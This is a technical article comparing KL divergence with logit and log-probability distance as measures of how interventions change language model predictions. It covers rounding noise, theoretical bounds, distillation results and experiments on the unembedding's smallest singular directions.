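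Log-probability distance is symmetric, so researchers don't have to choose a direction, as they do with KL. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, which limits the combined effect of several steps. If approximating one layer moves the prediction by a distance of 3, and then approximating another moves it by 4, the two approximations together move it by at most 7.

KL doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so the KL of a combined change can exceed the sum of the KLs of its steps. KL grows with the square of a small change, so two equal steps in the same direction, each with a KL of 0.01 nats, have a combined KL of about 0.04 nats. The squared Aitchison distance, which Xu uses, also violates the inequality, but its square root satisfies it. A metric doesn't have to weight tokens equally. For example, the square root of Jensen–Shannon divergence is a metric, and it gives little weight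 to tokens that stay unlikely.

### Numerical noise

Equal weighting also makes the distance sensitive to rounding. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of values with few significant digits. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart (Fuadi, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*). Rounding a logit in this range creates an error of up to 0.0625 in either direction, with a root-mean-square of $0.125/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.036. If the errors are independent across 50,000 tokens, the centred distance from the exact logits is $0.036 \times \sqrt{50{,}000}$, or about 8. But KL is at most about 0.0007 nats, half the variance of the errors.

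So rounding alone can produce a centred distance eight times that of change A, which swaps the model's two most likely tokens, even though the KL from rounding is about 300 times smaller than A's. The raw distance is even noisier than the centred one, because an error in a likely token's logit shifts the normaliser and so every other log-probability. With the milk example's probabilities, the raw distance would typically be near 10.

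The milk example's logits run from 0 to 12.61. Adding 18 to all of them would put them between 16 and 32, which wouldn't change the prediction in exact arithmetic but would make bfloat16 rounding coarser. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram et al., 2026) studies this problem in training, where the mean logit can drift far from zero over a long run. It compares bfloat16 logits with 32-bit logits computed from the same hidden states. In small models trained at high learning rates, both the root-mean-square logit error and the KL grew by orders of magnitude before training failed.

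Running the original and perturbed models on the same machine avoids some of the noise. Fuadi and colleagues repeated a run on the same hardware and got bit-identical logits, so an intervention that does nothing should have a distance of zero. Rounding can still distort the distance for small interventions. Suppose every logit is between 16 and 32 and moves by 0.01, half of them up and half down. About 8% cross a rounding boundary and jump by 0.125, and the rest appear not to move. Over 50,000 tokens, the measured distance is then about 7.9, while the true distance is 2.2.

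Different hardware adds more noise. Fuadi and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B with the same weights and inputs on an NVIDIA and an AMD processor. The mean squared difference between the raw logits was 0.0053, an uncentred distance of about 26 over the model's 128,256 tokens, but KL was only 0.0002 nats. Switching the AMD run to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing, raised the squared difference by 11% but lowered KL by 31%.

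*Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) makes use of this difference. Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which creates rounding errors. Before quantising Phi-4-mini's unembedding, the method subtracts a shared vector from every token's unembedding vector. In exact arithmetic this doesn't change the output probabilities, but it changes which logits the rounding errors affect. Subtracting the mean vector gave the smallest total logit error, but a shift four times as large gave a lower KL. With one standard quantisation method, the larger shift multiplied the squared logit error by 2.66 compared with no shift, yet cut KL by 61%. Most of the extra error was on improbable tokens. The least probable group contributed under 0.5% of the Fisher term even after its error had more than doubled.

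More precise arithmetic is the obvious remedy. According to figures in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, rounding errors in FP16 are about an eighth as large as in bfloat16, which would reduce the distance of 8 to about 1. With 32-bit numbers, two implementations of attention agreed to within 10⁻⁴ in every logit, so the distance over 50,000 tokens could be at most 0.02. Xu ran every model in 32-bit arithmetic, including those with weights stored in bfloat16.

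Recomputing only the final step, the unembedding, at higher precision may be enough. Brett (2026), in *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds*, measured the gap between the top two logits at 256,577 positions in Qwen3.5-4B. In bfloat16, the gaps took only 223 distinct values. When Brett converted the final hidden states to 32 bits and applied the unembedding again, they took 238,399. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) also estimates that the unembedding is the main source of rounding error in the logits, though the estimate depends on simple assumptions about how errors accumulate. Recomputing this step can't remove errors already in the hidden state. When Fuadi and colleagues ran the whole of another model, Jais 8B, in 32-bit arithmetic on the AMD processor, its squared logit difference from the NVIDIA run fell by only 43%. Part of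 the remaining difference may have come from the NVIDIA run, which stayed in bfloat16.

KL is also subject to rounding error. When two distributions are close, its positive and negative terms nearly cancel, so rounding can make the total slightly negative. The error is minor with 32-bit log-probabilities. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that for true KLs between 0.001 and 0.014 nats, rounding changed the average of the sampled estimates by less than eight parts in a million.

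### Masked tokens and padding rows

Software sometimes forbids tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity, for example to force a model to write valid code. If a token is forbidden in only one of the two runs, both the raw and the centred distance are infinite. If it is forbidden in both, computing the distance means subtracting minus infinity from minus infinity, which is undefined. Nielsen and colleagues allow their metric to be infinite for this kind of reason, and show that it is finite if every probability stays above some positive minimum. Statisticians have the same problem with sequencing data when a species goes undetected, because its count is recorded as zero and the log of zero is minus infinity.

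Some programs use a large negative number, such as −10,000, in place of minus infinity, which keeps the distance finite. But if only one run masks a token, that token contributes roughly 10,000 to the distance, so the programmer's choice of number determines the result. If both runs mask the token, its logit change is zero, but its log-probability still changes with the normaliser. A thousand such tokens would add 480 to the squared raw distance if the normaliser changed by ln 2. It is safer to drop masked tokens from both distributions before computing the distance. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one doesn't change the centred distance, because it adds the same constant to every log-probability in a distribution.

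Padding rows, which correspond to no token, are harder to notice. They exist because developers often round the size of the unembedding up to a convenient multiple. Pythia's, for instance, has 50,304 rows, which is 393 times 128. Xu included reserved and padding rows in the calculations and found that the padding rows had a mean probability below 3×10⁻⁷, so they count toward the logit distance but hardly affect KL. If a hundred such rows each moved by 0.1, they would add 1 to the squared raw distance, slightly more than change A's total.

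### Keeping only the most likely tokens

Restricting the distance to the $k$ most likely tokens removes most of the tail, along with its noise. With only "cup" and "glass" kept in the milk example, the raw distance is 0.98 for change A, 0.17 for C and 0.0003 for B, the same ranking as under KL. But the result depends on which distribution is used to choose the tokens. Under B, the raised token is the third most likely in the perturbed distribution. The distance over that distribution's top three tokens is 4.6, but the original top three would almost certainly leave the raised token out. Using every token in either list at least makes the choice symmetric.

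The lists can differ even without an intervention. Fuadi and colleagues compared the 64 most likely tokens on the two processors and found that, on average, about 62 were the same.

Rescaling the kept probabilities to sum to one can hide an effect completely. Under both B and C, "cup" and "glass" lose the same fraction of their probability, so their rescaled probabilities don't change. Brett approximates the Fisher term with a rescaled top five to save computation, and acknowledges that this ignores the long tail. Adding one entry for all other tokens together, as in the shortcut for computing KL, avoids the problem. With "cup", "glass" and one such entry, the raw distances are 0.98 for A, 0.71 for C and 0.002 for B, which again matches KL's order.

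## How far each measure bounds the other

KL and log-probability distance can rank changes in opposite orders, but each bounds the other. A small centred distance guarantees a small KL. KL also bounds the distance, but for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens this bound is so loose that a small KL barely restricts the distance.

### One formula with two sets of weights

The two sums over pairs of tokens that Xu compares are one formula with different weights. Both add up squared changes in log-odds. The log-odds of two tokens is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which equals the difference between their logits, so an intervention changes it by $\delta_t - \delta_s$. For any weights $w_t$ that sum to one, the weighted variance of the logit changes is

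$$\mathrm{Var}_w(\delta) = \sum_{s<t} w_s\, w_t\, (\delta_t - \delta_s)^2.$$

This holds because if we draw two tokens independently with probabilities $w$, the average squared difference between their logit changes is twice the variance, and each pair can come up in two orders.

If the weights are the original probabilities, the formula gives twice the Fisher term. If every weight is $1/V$, it gives $D^2/V$, where $D$ is the centred distance.

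In the milk example, change A swaps the probabilities of "cup" and "glass", which changes the log-odds between them by 1.39. This pair supplies 89% of the Fisher term but only 0.004% of $D^2$. The rest of $D^2$ comes from about 100,000 pairs that join "cup" or "glass" to a tail token.

### Raising the temperature

A single setting, the softmax temperature, turns one set of weights into the other. A temperature $T$ divides every logit by $T$ before the softmax, so values above 1 flatten the prediction. Applied to both the original and the perturbed logits, it also divides every logit change by $T$. As $T$ grows, the changes become so small that the Fisher term is an accurate approximation, and

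$$T^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,q_T) \;\approx\; \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}_{p_T}(\delta) \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{D^2}{2V}.$$

The last step holds because $p_T$, the original prediction at temperature $T$, approaches the uniform distribution, which gives every token a weight of $1/V$.

The table gives $T^2\,\mathrm{KL}$, in millionths of a nat, for the three changes. Change B makes one tail token a hundred times as likely, and change C doubles the probability of the whole tail.

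| Temperature | Change A | Change B | Change C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 208,000 | 189 | 36,700 |
| 2 | 4,370 | 526 | 5,220 |
| 5 | 112 | 295 | 145 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 215 | 14.8 |
| Limit, $D^2/(2V)$ | 9.6 | 212 | 13.2 |

At a temperature of 1, the order is A, C, B. At 2, the tail has 98% of the original probability, and C ranks above A. By 5, the order is B, C, A, the same as under centred distance. Real models have less even tails, so their order would change at other temperatures than these, but Xu observes the same kind of shift in them.

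This limit also appears in distillation, where a "student" model learns to imitate the predictions of a "teacher". Xu credits Hinton and colleagues with observing in 2015 that matching predictions at a high temperature amounts to matching logits.

### What a small distance guarantees

The Fisher term is only approximate because it uses the original probabilities throughout, while the probabilities change as the logits do. An exact version lets the weights change too. Suppose the intervention adds only a fraction $s$ of each logit change, and let $p^{(s)}$ be the resulting prediction, which runs from $p$ at $s=0$ to $q$ at $s=1$. Then

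$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \int_0^1 (1-s)\,\mathrm{Var}_{p^{(s)}}(\delta)\,ds.$$

The factor $(1-s)$ integrates to one half, so KL is at most half of the largest variance along the way. A variance, whatever the weights, is at most a quarter of the squared range. If $a$ and $b$ are the largest and smallest logit changes after centring, the squared range is $(a-b)^2$, which is at most $2(a^2+b^2)$ and therefore at most $2D^2$. The variance is then at most $D^2/2$, and

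$$D^2 \ge 4\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

Nielsen and colleagues prove the slightly weaker $D^2 \ge 2\,\mathrm{KL}$ in their 2026 paper, with a similar argument that bounds the variance by $D^2$ instead of $D^2/2$. The constant cannot be larger than 4. If a model splits its prediction evenly between "cup" and "glass", and one logit rises by a small $\epsilon$ while the other falls by $\epsilon$, then $D^2$ is $2\epsilon^2$ and KL is about $\epsilon^2/2$, a ratio of about 4.

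A centred distance of 0.2 therefore means that KL is at most 0.01 nats. Reverse KL has the same limit because the distance is symmetric. A raw log-probability distance of 0.2 also limits both KLs to 0.01 nats, because the raw distance is never smaller than the centred one.

The guarantee is of little use for larger distances. If the logits of 50,000 tokens each move by 0.01, half up and half down, the centred distance $D$ is 2.2, and the limit of $D^2/4$ allows a KL of up to 1.25 nats. The actual KL can't exceed 0.00005 nats, because the changes in any two logits differ by at most 0.02. The limit is close to the true KL only when the whole change falls on a few likely tokens.

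### What a small KL guarantees

Without further assumptions, a small KL places no limit on the log-probability distance. If a token's probability falls from 10⁻⁶ to its square, 10⁻¹², and the other tokens share the difference, its log-probability changes by 13.8, but KL is only 0.000013 nats. Squaring a lower starting probability makes the distance larger and KL smaller.

Nielsen and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming a floor. If neither distribution gives any token a probability below $\tau$, and $\tau$ is less than a third, their theorem states that

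$$D^2 \le \frac{4\ln^2\tau}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The proof compares the two measures token by token. Writing $x_t = p_t/q_t$, KL equals

$$\sum_t q_t\,(x_t\ln x_t - x_t + 1),$$

in which no term is negative. The squared raw distance is the sum of $\ln^2 x_t$. The ratio of $\ln^2 x$ to the bracket is largest when $x$ is smallest. Because of the floor, $x$ can't be below $\tau$, and at that point the ratio is less than $4\ln^2\tau$. Each bracket in the KL sum also has a weight $q_t$ of at least $\tau$, which accounts for the division by $\tau$. The result limits the raw distance first, and the centred distance follows because it can't be larger.

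In the milk example, each tail token has a probability of about $2\times10^{-6}$. If the floor $\tau$ is set to this value, $\ln\tau$ is −13.1 and the factor in front of KL is about $3.4\times10^8$. A KL of 0.01 nats then guarantees only that the distance is below about 1,860.

That excludes nothing, because the probability floor alone keeps the distance below 660. In the most distant pair of distributions the floor permits, one gives half of the 50,000 tokens a probability of $3.8\times10^{-5}$ each and the other half the floor probability, and the second swaps the two halves. Every log-probability then differs by ln 19, so the distance is 658. The theorem gives a tighter limit than the floor only when KL is below about 0.0013 nats. For change B, whose KL is 0.00019 nats, it allows a distance of up to about 255, while the actual distance is 4.6.

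Most of this weakness would remain even with a better proof. Nielsen and colleagues give a two-token example in which one token's probability falls from $2\tau$ to $\tau$. With the same $\tau$, the squared raw distance is 0.48 and KL is less than a millionth of a nat, so the squared distance is already about 600,000 times the KL. The division by $\tau$ is therefore unavoidable. They also show that replacing KL with Jensen–Shannon divergence wouldn't help.

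Larger vocabularies loosen the limit further, since $\tau$ can't exceed $1/V$ when the probabilities sum to one. Real predictions also contain tokens far less likely than $2\times10^{-6}$. An intervention may also push some tokens below any floor that holds for the original distribution. For that case, Nielsen and colleagues prove a looser limit, which adds a term of $9\,\mathrm{KL}^2/\tau^2$. This limit applies at a single position but not to averages, because a small average KL doesn't limit the average of its square.

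### Near-identical predictions from different representations

A weak guarantee about the log-probability distance also means a weak guarantee about the model's internal state. A model's prediction depends on its final hidden state and its unembedding vectors, and more than one combination can produce the same prediction. For example, doubling every final hidden state and halving every unembedding vector leaves the predictions unchanged. But if two models make identical predictions on every input, and their final hidden states and unembedding vectors each span the whole representation space, then an invertible linear map turns one model's final hidden states into the other's.

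Two separately trained models never match exactly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small KL divergence between two models' predictions doesn't imply a nearly linear relation between their final hidden states. For any threshold above zero, there are two models whose KL is below it but whose final hidden states can't be aligned by any linear map.

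The proof constructs such a pair of models. In the first, all unembedding vectors have the same length $\rho$, and each input's hidden state is closest in angle to one label's vector, which makes that label the top prediction. The second model shuffles the same vectors among the labels. Each input's hidden state moves with its top label's vector, so the hidden state keeps the same length and the same angle to that vector.

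In two dimensions, one can picture the labels around a circle. If "truck" lies between "automobile" and "ship" in the first model, the shuffle might place it between "automobile" and "horse" in the second. Both models still rank "truck" first for a picture of a truck, but they order the other labels differently. As $\rho$ grows, the top label's probability approaches one in both models, so the KL divergence between them approaches zero. The hidden states do not change, and for a suitable shuffle no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

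Nielsen and colleagues simulated this with lengths $\rho$ from 3 to 18. As $\rho$ increased, KL fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats. The mean canonical correlation between the two models' hidden states never rose above 0.001, where 1 means that an invertible linear map relates the two sets of vectors and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The centred distance between the models would have grown sixfold over the same range, because every logit is proportional to $\rho$.

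There is some evidence that training can produce this kind of shuffle. The 2025 paper reports on image classifiers with two-dimensional hidden states, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two runs placed "truck" between different neighbours, as in the example above, and had a canonical correlation of 0.55 despite nearly equal test losses. But the KL between them was about 1.1 nats, so the two models weren't close in KL. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations, which suggests that the worst cases may be rarer in large models.

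A small centred distance does give a guarantee. The 2026 paper by Nielsen and colleagues proves that the mean canonical correlation is at least

$$1 - \frac{D^2}{m\,\mu_m},$$

where $D^2$ is now the average over inputs and $m$ is the number of coordinates in the hidden state. The quantity $\mu_m$ is the variance of the logits across inputs along the direction in which the model uses them least. If the model barely uses some direction, $\mu_m$ is small and even this guarantee is weak. They also prove that if a linear readout of one model's hidden state predicts some concept, the centred distance limits how much worse the best linear readout of the other model can be.

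Interventions are a simpler case because the unembedding stays the same, so one can compare the states before and after directly, without looking for a linear map. If the unembedding maps no direction of the state to zero, a centred distance of zero means that the normalised final state hasn't changed. That state can change a lot while the KL stays close to zero, as long as the change mostly affects the logits of unlikely tokens.

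### Distillation experiments

Nielsen and colleagues tested the practical consequences by distilling classifiers for images and synthetic data. One group of student models minimised KL divergence to the teacher, and a second minimised the squared centred distance. A third minimised the sum of absolute differences between centred logits, which tends to make training more stable.

The synthetic data had two-dimensional inputs and seven labels. CIFAR-100 contains photographs in 100 classes. The third dataset contained generated pictures of birds from 33 classes, each with an annotated attribute such as the colour of the crest. The bird teachers learned to predict both the class and the attribute, and the experimenters tested whether a linear classifier could read the attribute from each student's hidden state. The results are averages over five teachers with five students of each kind.

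| | Teacher | KL students | Absolute-difference students | Squared-distance students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation with teacher, synthetic | – | 0.580 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Canonical correlation with teacher, CIFAR-100 | – | 0.515 | 0.767 | 0.763 |
| Canonical correlation with teacher, birds | – | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Class accuracy, synthetic | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Class accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 54.0% | 48.0% | 49.2% | 49.3% |
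| Class accuracy, birds | 91% | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| Attribute accuracy, birds | 92% | 6% | 75% | 72% |

The students trained with KL classified the birds slightly better than their teachers did, but their hidden states had lost nearly all linearly readable information about the attributes. The students trained to match logits kept most of that information. Presumably the teacher's logits for unlikely classes carried information about the attributes, and KL penalized the student only slightly for not matching them.

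The comparison doesn't completely isolate the choice of measure. On the synthetic and bird data, the students trained on logits also reached a lower KL to the teacher than those trained on KL. The KL-trained students therefore hadn't reached the lowest KL available, and some of the difference may come from how easy each objective is to optimize.

None of these experiments used language models, and all of them compared separately trained models, which can arrange their hidden states in entirely different ways. An intervention starts from a single model. Nielsen and colleagues list experiments on language models as future work, and warn that if the teacher's logits for unlikely labels are noise, a student that matches them will learn the noise. They also mention reports that models trained with the usual loss, which is closely related to KL, often do have linearly similar representations. Since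 closeness in KL can't explain this similarity, the early stages of training may help produce it.

### When sampling supplies the weights

In one setting, an unweighted distance between log-probabilities approximates KL. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* represents each of 1,018 models by a list of the log-probabilities that the model gives to 10,000 fixed passages of text. After each model's mean is subtracted from its list, the squared Euclidean distance between two lists, divided by the number of passages, is approximately twice the KL between the two models' distributions over texts.

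The formula has no probability weights, but the sampling supplies them, as in the same paper's token-level comparison of two Llama-2 models. The squared distance per passage therefore estimates the probability-weighted variance of the log-probability differences, which is twice the Fisher term. If the list contained every possible text exactly once, the same calculation would give a centred distance with equal weights.

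The milk example works the same way, with tokens in place of texts. Suppose we sample 10,000 next tokens from the original model and get exactly 6,000 "cup", 3,000 "glass" and 1,000 tail tokens. Under change A, half the variance of the log-probability changes over this sample is 0.195, the same as the Fisher term. Under change B, only one token's log-probability changes by a different amount from the rest, and that token has a 98% chance of never appearing in the sample. If it doesn't appear, all 10,000 changes are equal and the estimated KL is zero. If it appears once, the estimate is 0.0011 nats, more than five times the true KL.

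Rare, extreme values can also be a problem with real texts. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models* clipped the lowest 2% of log-probabilities to a threshold because very low values had a large effect on the squared distances.

The approximation also assumes that both models are close to the distribution that produced the texts. In the paper's test on pairs from 287 models that share a tokeniser, the squared distances had a correlation of 0.904 with KL. But those KL values were estimates built from the log-probabilities of individual tokens, because computing the true KL over whole texts was impractical.

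Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) provide a more direct test in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*. They extended the method to prompts and responses by using the log-probability of a fixed response given its prompt. To check the distances, they sampled responses from each model and estimated KL from the average log-ratio of the probabilities that two models assigned to those responses. The rank correlation between the two estimates was 0.94 among eight models with 10,000 prompts, and 0.83 among 24 models with 1,000 prompts. They caution that the approximation can fail when models are far from the distribution that generated the data.

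The method is attractive mainly because it needs little computation. Each model processes the texts only once, and comparing any two models then takes simple arithmetic. The method also works for models with different vocabularies, because every model assigns a probability to the whole text. Projecting the lists onto two dimensions produces a map on which models of the same family are usually close together.

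Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, used log-probability distances to find typical sizes of KL divergence, in bits per byte of text. Late in Pythia training, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart differed by 0.01 to 0.05. Pythia models with 410 million parameters, trained from different random seeds, differed by about 0.1. Fine-tuning changed a model by a median of 0.40, and randomly chosen models of any type differed by a median of 2.2.

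Whether the small-change approximation holds depends on the size of the change at each token, because KL and variance both roughly add up over the tokens of a text. It can therefore hold at 0.1 bits per byte, even though that adds up to 67 nats over a passage of average length. If a token is about four bytes long, 0.1 bits per byte is about 0.3 nats per token. But 2.2 bits per byte is about 6 nats per token, which is far too large for the approximation, so the largest distances are safer to read as a ranking than as values of KL.

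## Where the two disagree at the last hidden state

The bounds allow KL and centred logit distance to disagree widely, and the two also disagree in real models. Xu made about 200,000 changes to the final hidden states of ten language models and computed both measures for each. Changes along one group of directions produced a smaller centred logit distance than random changes of the same length, but several times the KL.

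### Singular directions

The unembedding is a linear map, so moving the normalised hidden state one unit in a given direction always changes the logits by the same pattern. Some directions change them more than others. A singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions whose logit patterns are also perpendicular to one another. If the mean over the vocabulary is removed first, as Xu does, each direction's singular value $\sigma_i$ is the centred distance that a move of length one along it produces. For a change with components $c_i$ along these directions,

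$$D^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 c_i^2.$$

A toy version of the milk example shows how singular values can mislead. Suppose the hidden state has only two coordinates. A unit move along the first raises half of the tail logits by 0.01 and lowers the other half by 0.01. A unit move along the second lowers the logit of "cup" by 1 and raises that of "glass" by 1. The singular values are 2.24 and 1.41, so the first direction ranks higher. But a unit move along it produces a KL of only 0.000005 nats, while a unit move along the second produces 0.43 nats and makes "glass" the top token, with a probability of 0.72.

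### The experiment

Xu sorted each model's singular directions from the largest singular value to the smallest and divided them into twenty bands of equal size. The bands come from Cancedda (2024). *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* called the lowest 5% of directions "dark" because they have so little direct effect on the logits. In Pythia-1B, the lowest band contains 102 directions. The singular values in this band are small but not negligible, with a mean square across the ten models of 0.31 to 0.41 times the average over all directions.

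The intervention replaces the part of the state that lies in one band with its average over 512 calibration documents. For comparison, Xu did the same in eight random subspaces with as many dimensions as the band, then rescaled each random change to the length of the band's change on the same document. Hidden states vary unusually widely along the lowest band, so without rescaling, the band's change could have produced a larger KL just by being longer. In eight of the ten models, its squared length was 2.8 to 5.6 times that of the unscaled random changes.

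Xu tested seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. The main evaluation used the predictions at the 128th token of 1,024 web documents that were not used for calibration. Xu kept the final normalisation's scale at its original value so that the logits changed linearly with the hidden state.

### Small logit changes with a large KL

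In all ten models, changing the lowest band moved the logits less than random changes did. The squared centred distance was 0.09 to 0.29 times the random value, so the distance was about 30% to 54% as large. But KL was several times higher than for random changes, for example 3.5 and 4.1 times in the two Qwen models. The most probable token changed in 25% to 48% of documents, compared with 10% to 29% for random changes. Accuracy at predicting the actual next token fell by 3 to 20 percentage points, compared with at most 4 for random changes.

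The loss also rose more than under random changes. This is a useful check because the loss depends on what a person wrote and isn't weighted by the model's own prediction. The sum of squared changes in probability, which uses no logarithms, gave a similar result, at 2.6 to 14.9 times the random value.

The average rise in loss comes mainly from a minority of documents. In the median document, the loss after the band's change was between 0.13 nats lower and 0.02 nats higher than after random changes. The tenth of documents with the largest excess loss over random changes accounted for 63% to 115% of the total excess. Shares above 100% mean that the excess across the other documents was negative overall. The effect on KL was less concentrated. Relative to the squared centred distance, KL was higher for the band's change than for random changes in 77% to 92% of documents.

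For each band of singular directions, Xu divided the Fisher term, the small-change approximation to KL, by the squared centred distance, and compared the result with the same ratio for random changes. The two ratios were similar for most bands, so centred distance is a reasonable guide to the prediction change over most of the spectrum. Over the last few bands, the band's ratio rose steeply, reaching 12 to 38 times the random ratio in the lowest band.

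The directions with the largest singular values still have a large total effect, because changes along them move the logits a long way. Replacing the top band raised the loss by 0.96 to 1.75 nats in nine models, compared with 0.17 to 1.23 nats for the lowest band. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model where the lowest band had the larger effect, at 0.79 nats against 0.60 for the top band.

Xu repeated the comparison at earlier positions, on code, and on two instruction-tuned models. The lowest band had the larger KL and loss change in every combination except Qwen3-8B at the eighth token of code. A few directions in the Qwen bands have singular values near zero, so changes along them have almost no effect, which may partly explain the exception. In the main experiment, these directions accounted for about 40% of the squared length of the band's change. Excluding them raised the KL ratios for the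 two Qwen models from 3.5 to 7.7 and from 4.1 to 8.5.

### Differences between the leading candidates

If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the unembedding vectors of the two most probable tokens, changing the state by $\delta u$ changes their log-odds by $(w_1 - w_2)\cdot\delta u$. A change within one band can affect these log-odds only through the part of $w_1 - w_2$ in that band.

For two tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the lowest band contains only about 2% of the squared length of this difference, as expected from the band's small singular values. For the two leading candidates, it contains several times the 5% expected of a random direction, such as 18% to 28% at the earlier positions in web text.

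This is mostly because the leading candidates are common tokens. When Xu drew pairs in proportion to the tokens' average probability, the band's share was 7.2 to 10.8 times its share for a uniformly drawn pair. For the actual leading pair, the share was 1.29 to 1.59 times that of the probability-weighted pairs. Common tokens can differ considerably along a direction without giving it a large singular value, because every token counts equally toward the singular value and rare tokens greatly outnumber common ones.

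The share of the leading pair's difference that lies in the lowest band also helps explain why the loss is so concentrated. Documents with a larger share tended to have a higher KL relative to random changes, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.82. When Xu sorted the documents into ten groups by share, the excess loss was near or below zero in every group with an average share under 5%.

KL splits exactly across groups of tokens, so Xu could also measure which probabilities had moved. Probability moving between the leading pair and all other tokens accounted for 44% to 64% of the band's KL above that of random changes. Movement within the pair accounted for 27% to 51%, and movement among the other tokens for only 1% to 15%.

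The effect is broader than a swap between "cup" and "glass". In eight of the ten models, when the top token changed, the runner-up replaced it less often than it did under random changes. Other plausible tokens are probably involved, since the lowest band also contains a large share of the difference between the first and third candidates.

Xu also tested whether replacing the component in the lowest band can copy a preference between tokens from one document to another. Xu paired each recipient document with a donor whose top token was the recipient's second most likely, then replaced the recipient's component in that band with the donor's. In nine models, the median replacement closed 15% to 54% of the gap between the two documents' log-odds, beyond what random replacements closed. In Qwen3-8B the figure was 13%, with an interval that included zero. Randomly chosen donors produced no such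 shift, but on those documents the models typically assigned the recipient's top two tokens probabilities of only 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so there was little relevant preference to copy.

It is unclear why training would put these distinctions in the lowest band. In simplified models of next-token prediction, the weights that separate possible from impossible continuations keep growing, while the weights that set the odds among possible continuations stay finite and so could end up with small singular values. Xu suggests this as a possible explanation, but didn't track the directions during training, and the data didn't show the matching pattern in the top band.

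### The same changes at different temperatures

If KL's weights cause the disagreement, a high softmax temperature should remove it, because it evens out the weights. At a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens the prediction, the lowest band's KL was 3.6 to 10.4 times the random value. At a temperature of 8, it was 0.09 to 0.30 times the random value, almost exactly the ratio for squared centred distance. The hidden states and the changes to them were the same at every temperature, so this is strong evidence that the weights cause the disagreement.

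The excess loss was also larger when the original prediction was more concentrated. In the Pythia models, it averaged 0.23 to 2.02 nats in the most concentrated third of predictions and 0.01 to 0.33 nats in the least concentrated third.

### Earlier evidence that these directions matter little

Several earlier papers had treated the lowest singular directions as nearly irrelevant to the output. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 Small's singular values fall almost to zero for about the last dozen of 768 directions, and they called these directions an effective null space. Certain neurons write into these directions and increase the hidden state's norm. Normalisation then shrinks all the logits, which makes the model less confident, usually without changing its top token.

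This is compatible with Xu's result because the dozen directions are under 2% of the total, a smaller group than Xu's 5%, and Xu held the scale fixed, which excludes effects through normalisation. When Xu let the scale change normally, the lowest band's KL ratio was 1.00 to 1.21 times its fixed-scale value, so most of the band's effect must come directly through the logits.

In *HARP*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) used the lowest 5% of directions to detect false statements by language models. They wrote that the information lost by removing these directions could be safely ignored, and reported that the tokens the model would have generated kept their top rankings. Xu repeated the removal on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models they used. The original top token stayed first in 47% of documents, compared with 68% after random removals of equal length, and KL was 4.3 times as high. Xu's prompts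 and scoring were different, so this isn't an exact replication.

In the two Qwen base models, the measures disagreed on whether the removal changed the output more than random removals did. The original top token stayed first in 15% to 16% of documents after the removal, slightly more often than after random removals (5% to 13%). But its median rank fell to 3,434 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37,732 in Qwen3-8B, compared with 57 and 1,110 after random removals. KL was also 2.0 and 1.3 times as high as after random removals.

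Task accuracy can also fail to reflect the effect. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (*Calibration Across Layers*, 2025) removed the smallest 5%, 10% and 15% of singular values from Phi-2's unembedding, and the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed largely the same. A model can choose the same one of four answers even if its probabilities have changed, and in Xu's experiments the typical document had little excess loss anyway.

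### Compressing the unembedding

Low-rank compression shrinks a matrix by discarding some of its directions, usually those with the smallest singular values. This minimises the error in the matrix itself, but Xu's result suggests that it could discard directions that matter for prediction. Xu tested this by removing 5%, 10% and 20% of the unembedding's directions and comparing the loss with the loss from removing random directions. To remove directions, Xu replaced the state's component along them with its average.

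Removing the smallest singular values raised the loss more than random removal did in every model, even though it moved the logits less in almost all of them. With 20% removed, the difference in loss was 0.11 to 1.24 nats. Xu then ranked the same directions by the expected Fisher term of removing each one. Removing 20% by this ranking raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than random removal did. The directions removed under the two rankings overlapped by at most 27%.

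However, weighting tokens equally did not always lead to bad choices in the compression test. Xu also adapted a method from *SVD-LLM* (2024), which chooses what to remove by the error in a layer's outputs on sample text. At the unembedding, this method minimises the squared logit error, weighting every token equally. It did better than the Fisher ranking in eight of the ten models at 5% and 10%, and in nine at 20%.

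The adapted method does well because it accounts for the hidden states that actually occur. Replacing the component along direction $i$ with its average causes an expected squared logit error of $\sigma_i^2 s_i^2$, where $s_i^2$ is the variance of the hidden states along that direction. A ranking by singular value leaves out $s_i^2$, which is unusually large in the lowest band. The adapted method can also remove mixtures of singular directions, which the Fisher ranking can't do.

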